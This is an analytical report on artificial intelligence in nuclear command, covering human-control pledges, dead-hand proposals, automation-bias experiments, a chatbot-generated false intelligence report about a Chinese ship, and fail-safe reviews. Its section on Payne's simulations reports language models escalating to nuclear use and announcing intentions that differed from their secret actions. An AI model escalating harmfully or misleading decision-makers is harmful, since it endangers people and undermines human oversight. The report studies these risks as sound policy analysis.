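Agahi also points out that software that detects launches well may still lack the political and military context to judge, as Petrov did in 1983, whether a launch is a threat. Engineers could give the software political information, but then officers might count it twice. Suppose the software has already allowed for a crisis that raises the odds of an attack to 100 times their usual level, and reports a probability of 50 per cent. An officer who adjusts for the same crisis again will arrive at 99 per cent.

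### What governments have promised

The American nuclear policy review of 2022 committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for the critical steps in informing and executing a president's nuclear decision. In June 2022 the British defence ministry promised that, however it used artificial intelligence in its strategic systems, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". Later that summer, in a joint statement for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France undertook to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use.

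President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Peru on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. Their statement is narrower than the 2022 joint statement because it covers only the decision, not the information behind it. A government could comply while a computer detected the attack, assessed it and recommended the response.

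In December 2024, Congress added a statement of policy to the annual defence law that artificial intelligence should not compromise the checks that show an order is genuine, or the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The statement concerns what happens after the president has decided. A 2023 bill would have gone further by barring funding for any automated system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

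In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on artificial intelligence in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it the next month. The resolution urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that people will control and oversee command systems that use AI, and that these systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The United States and Russia both voted against it. The United States had already accepted human control as its own policy, and its vote against the international text did not withdraw its earlier promises.

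| Commitment | The launch decision | The information behind it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| American policy review, 2022 | Human in the loop | Human in the loop for "critical" actions | Policy, which a later government can change |
| British policy, 2022 | Human political control | Not mentioned | Policy |
| American, British and French statement, 2022 | Human control | Human control of "critical" actions | Political promise |
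| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Human control | Not mentioned | Political promise |
| American defence law, 2024 | Human action to carry it out | Not mentioned | Statement of policy in law |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Human control | Human oversight of the systems | Not binding |

None of these texts defines "human control", so hurriedly approving a computer's assessment might count. The joint statement also does not specify which actions are critical. Governments cannot check whether others keep humans in control, because they cannot inspect each other's command software.

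*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, January 2026) reports that Russia has made no comparable pledge. Russia seems not to have made one by early December either, although the claims about Perimeter's automatic mode drew wide attention that autumn. It may see an advantage in leaving other governments unsure, as American officials did with launch on warning in the 1970s, so its silence does not prove that it wants automatic retaliation. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, has also expired, which removes one obvious setting for negotiating a pledge.

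### The proposal for an American automatic response

In August 2019, two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in the online journal *War on the Rocks* that the United States needed its own "dead hand". They proposed a system based on artificial intelligence that would detect an attack and direct a response according to "predetermined response decisions". They later made the same argument again in the journal.

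Schwartz and Horowitz set out the reasoning. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could leave a government much less time to respond. An enemy might then hope to destroy the command system, or kill the president, before anyone ordered retaliation. If retaliation would follow anyway, the enemy would have no reason to try. A frightened president would also have less reason to fire early, which is the benefit Yarynich had claimed for Perimeter.

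The proposal addresses a real weakness, since an attack from a nearby submarine could leave the president no time to decide. But American missile submarines can retaliate later if someone with authority survives and can reach them. Airborne command posts and advance authority for officers are meant to ensure this, and under both a person still decides whether to retaliate.

Automatic retaliation on warning would also turn false alarms into launches. In the earlier example, two sensors that shared 1 per cent of their false alarms would both be wrong at the same time about once a century. People have dismissed every false nuclear alarm so far. A machine set to fire when both sensors agreed would avoid a mistaken launch only if no shared false alarm occurred or its designers had foreseen the fault.

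A government could reduce the risk by switching the system on only in a crisis. If it did so for two weeks in every ten years, and alarms were no more common in a crisis than at other times, the expected rate would fall to one false launch in about 26,000 years. The rate would probably be higher than that, because in a crisis rivals move forces, test missiles and interfere with each other's sensors, which should make both false alarms and mistaken readings of real events more common.

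Schwartz and Horowitz list other objections. Hackers might trigger or disable the system, and it could react too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake. Machine-learning programs are also hard to interpret and have no data from a real nuclear war to learn from, much as SDI's programmers had none from a real missile attack. Nearly all scholars, including those relatively hopeful about automation, see a substantial risk in removing people from the decision.

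### Whether automated threats are more believable

A government might automate nuclear launch for a less defensive reason, to make its threats more believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. That risk would not stop a computer from launching unless its programmers designed it to. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a country such as Russia could use automation to protect a conquest.

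Three survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. Each described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, a Russian artificial intelligence system will launch automatically if its sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated version they have also confirmed that the system is switched on.

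The first experiment told some participants explicitly that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed this sentence from the two later experiments because a real system might allow someone to override the computer. Members of the public read one version of the threat, but the sample of Members of Parliament (MPs) was so small that each MP read both, in random order.

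| Experiment | Sample | Expected chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Support for defying the threat | Expected chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | 12.3 percentage points higher if automated | Lower | More than 13 points higher |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
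| October 2024 | 117 Members of Parliament | No significant difference, about 39% for both | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary one. Automation did not make participants see Russia as significantly more threatening or want higher military spending, so using it would apparently have done Russia little extra political harm. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported military action in either case.

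The results for the politicians are harder to interpret. The politicians were less willing to defy the automated threat, but they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to make them more cautious by making the threat more believable. They suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about how a machine would behave, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

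Both explanations are plausible, but the 9-point difference could also be due to chance. The probability of a difference that large arising by chance was about 2 per cent. Because the experiment compared three outcomes among the politicians, a common correction would require a probability of 1.7 per cent or less. The result is close to that threshold, and in a sample of 117 it depends on the answers of about ten people.

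Participants in the scenario also learned for certain that the machine was on. A real government would have only a claim by Putin, some intelligence of uncertain quality and perhaps a demonstration, and it might conclude that he was bluffing about the computer as well as the weapon. Schwartz and Horowitz recognise this problem and suggest studying it separately.

The gain to the country making the threat would also have to outweigh the danger of an accident. Suppose automation raises by 9 percentage points the chance that NATO backs down, and a nuclear war would be 100 times as bad for Russia as keeping Estonia would be good. Automation would then benefit Russia only if it added less than about 1 in 1,100 to the chance of war. These figures are invented, and a politician's answer to a survey is a poor guide to what an alliance would do. But a system that fires when its sensors detect the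 deployment of strike aircraft could easily add more risk than this, since aircraft move constantly in a crisis.

The experiments are good evidence that some people react more cautiously to an automated threat, but much weaker evidence that a leader would gain by making one. Schwartz and Horowitz advise against such systems, but think governments should prepare for the possibility that a rival will be tempted to adopt them.

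### How far people follow a machine's advice

A small online experiment put 113 people in a position somewhat like Petrov's. Each participant had 105 seconds to judge each of five crises between the United States and North Korea and decide whether to strike first. All participants saw 25 warning indicators, and two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from artificial intelligence.

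In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the assessment gave a 67 per cent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a strike. Of those who had seen only good advice until then, 31.4 per cent (about 11 people) attacked, compared with 8.8 per cent (about 3) of those who had no such advice and 9.1 per cent (about 4) of those who had earlier seen the software make an obvious mistake. The groups were small.

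Most participants had no relevant expertise, and nobody would suffer if they were wrong, so the experiment does not show how often a trained warning officer would make the same mistake. It also had no group that received the same bad advice from a human expert, so some of the effect may have been ordinary deference to advice. Its most useful finding is that one visible failure seemed to restore participants' caution. Hawley's recommendation of harder training for Patriot crews is consistent with this finding.

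### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, could also advise leaders on a rival's intentions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

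In every turn, both players first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, with no numbers for severity. With a small probability, the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

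| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons here are smaller nuclear weapons for use against military forces. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in one of the three cases where it occurred. In the other two, GPT-5.2 reached it by accident, after choosing a very severe action that the program then made worse. Such accidents matter more when a player is already near the top of the scale, because even a small escalation beyond the chosen action can result in all-out war.

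No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadline set the turn on which the game would end and a loss would become final. It did not shorten the time a model had to think, so it was unlike the time limit on a president with seven minutes to decide. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

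The rates of nuclear use are weak evidence of how often a government would use nuclear weapons on a model's advice. The models were playing a game with a winner and a loser, no human players faced the same scenarios, and a real leader could reject the advice. Newer models, or the same ones with different instructions, might also behave differently. Payne published the code and the results, so other researchers can test this. He also cites earlier studies with simpler scenarios in which several models escalated, including one in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts.

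Payne's evidence on prediction may be more useful for real command, because officials might ask a model to assess a rival. The models often described their opponents well. In one game, Gemini's assessment included the possibility that GPT-5.2's habit of not carrying out its threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make another threat. GPT-5.2's next move ended in all-out war. A model used as an adviser can therefore identify the right danger but give the wrong forecast, and a summary containing only the forecast would leave the decision-maker without the warning.

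### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises what four people familiar with the case told CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used artificial intelligence again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made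 it look like ordinary, checked work.

Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials called off the operation after looking more closely at the intelligence. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command did not immediately comment, so the public account rests on anonymous sources.

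One of them said that the report "almost started a war". This may be too strong. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemicals for weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks, and inspectors in Saudi Arabia found no such chemicals. The Chinese government was furious, but the two countries did not come close to war. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous, especially if somebody had died, but it would have taken several further decisions to turn the boarding into a war.

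The *Yinhe* incident also shows that analysts could make this kind of mistake without artificial intelligence. Jacquelyn Schneider, a war-games specialist at Stanford University and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. In her view, artificial intelligence makes it much easier to feel confident while knowing less about the sources.

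Keating considers the case a textbook example of automation bias. That fits the analyst, who apparently accepted the chatbot's answer, but the officials who stopped the operation did the opposite. They seem to have had time to check because a cargo ship is slow. Nuclear warning officers have only a few minutes, which is too short to trace a sentence in a summary back to an intercepted message.

A worse error during the same war went uncorrected. On 28 February an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people. Keating writes that outdated data in a targeting system was the likely cause, though the role of artificial intelligence is still disputed. The school was one of 1,000 targets that day, or about one every 86 seconds. That pace makes it easy to miss an outdated database entry, even though many people can review targets at once and some of the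 work would have been done earlier.

Both cases show how a false statement can enter a military organisation through an office far from nuclear command and reach people who believe someone else has checked it. They involved conventional forces, and neither can be used to estimate an error rate for nuclear warning.

### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants all nuclear-armed states to hold fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of nuclear weapons and related systems meant to reduce the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States completed one at the end of the Cold War, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The organisation now wants the reviews to cover artificial intelligence, partly because developers of advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials do not understand the models.

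A review is a good way to find hidden connections, such as two supposedly independent warnings that pass through the same program. A review before June 1980 might also have found the missing check on NORAD's outgoing messages.

It would have been less likely to prevent the report on the Chinese ship. The analyst did not work in nuclear command, and reviewers who looked only at nuclear equipment would not have examined that chatbot. They would need to trace the information in the president's briefing back to every office that supplies it. Schuler notes that different parts of the military use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what artificial intelligence produces. A rule requiring every report to identify AI-generated material and link it to the original evidence would address this error more directly.

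Timing is also a difficulty, because reviewers may take a year or more and a company can change a model several times in that period. The Nuclear Threat Initiative acknowledges that older assumptions may no longer hold, such as that engineers can test a system adequately and that it will behave as designed. Reviewers would therefore have to set conditions for later updates as well as approve the version they examined.

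### More time and independent checks

More time to decide would help most with errors that people can find by examining the evidence, as they did with the ship. A president could gain that time by giving up launch on warning, at the risk of losing many land-based missiles in a real attack.

Artificial intelligence could give the president more time to decide. If software shortened the assessment by two minutes, the president would have nine minutes instead of Blair's seven. But the gain would disappear if officials used it to demand a faster response, or if a rival's new missiles arrived two minutes sooner. The extra time would also be of little use if everyone spent it asking the same program for further details.

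A check by a second person is less useful if both people rely on the same information. Suppose each of two officers would miss a false report one time in five. If they work from separate evidence and their errors are independent, both will miss it one time in 25. If they read the same summary and make the same mistake, the rate stays at one in five. Two pieces of software can also fail together if they were trained on similar data.

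*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes three kinds of safeguard that nuclear states have developed, and suggests adapting them for other automated forces. Two of these are authentication, which proves that an order is genuine, and limits on how many weapons a single compromised point can control. They protect well against hackers and faulty machines in the chain below the president, but they would not have stopped the operation against the ship, because real commanders ordered it on the basis of a false report.

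The remaining safeguard is a check on the order itself, such as requiring more than one person to agree to it. This could catch a decision based on bad advice, provided the second person had separate information. American presidents face no such check. Torges notes that commanders often resist this kind of check because it limits their power, and they usually have to agree before anyone can introduce it.
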